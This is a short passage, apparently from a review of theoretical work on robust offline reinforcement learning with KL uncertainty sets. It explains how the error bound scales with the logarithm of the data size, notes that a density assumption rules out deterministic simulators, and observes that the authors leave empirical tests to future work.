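For KL sets, the part of the error bound that comes from the transition model is worse still. It shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of offline records, because the dual form contains the same logarithm that produced the exponential constant for finite models. In the same example with a small radius, halving this part of the bound on the typical error from its value at 10,000 records would take about $4 \times 10^{22}$ records. The actual error may be smaller than the bound, so the real requirement could be far lower.

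The theory assumes that, after any state and action, the probability density of every next state exceeds some positive constant. This guarantees that the data eventually cover any state the adversary might choose, but it rules out deterministic simulators and any environment where some states cannot be reached in one step. Huang and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy's robust return falls short of the best possible. They leave numerical tests to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how accurate the critic is in practice or how well its policies perform.
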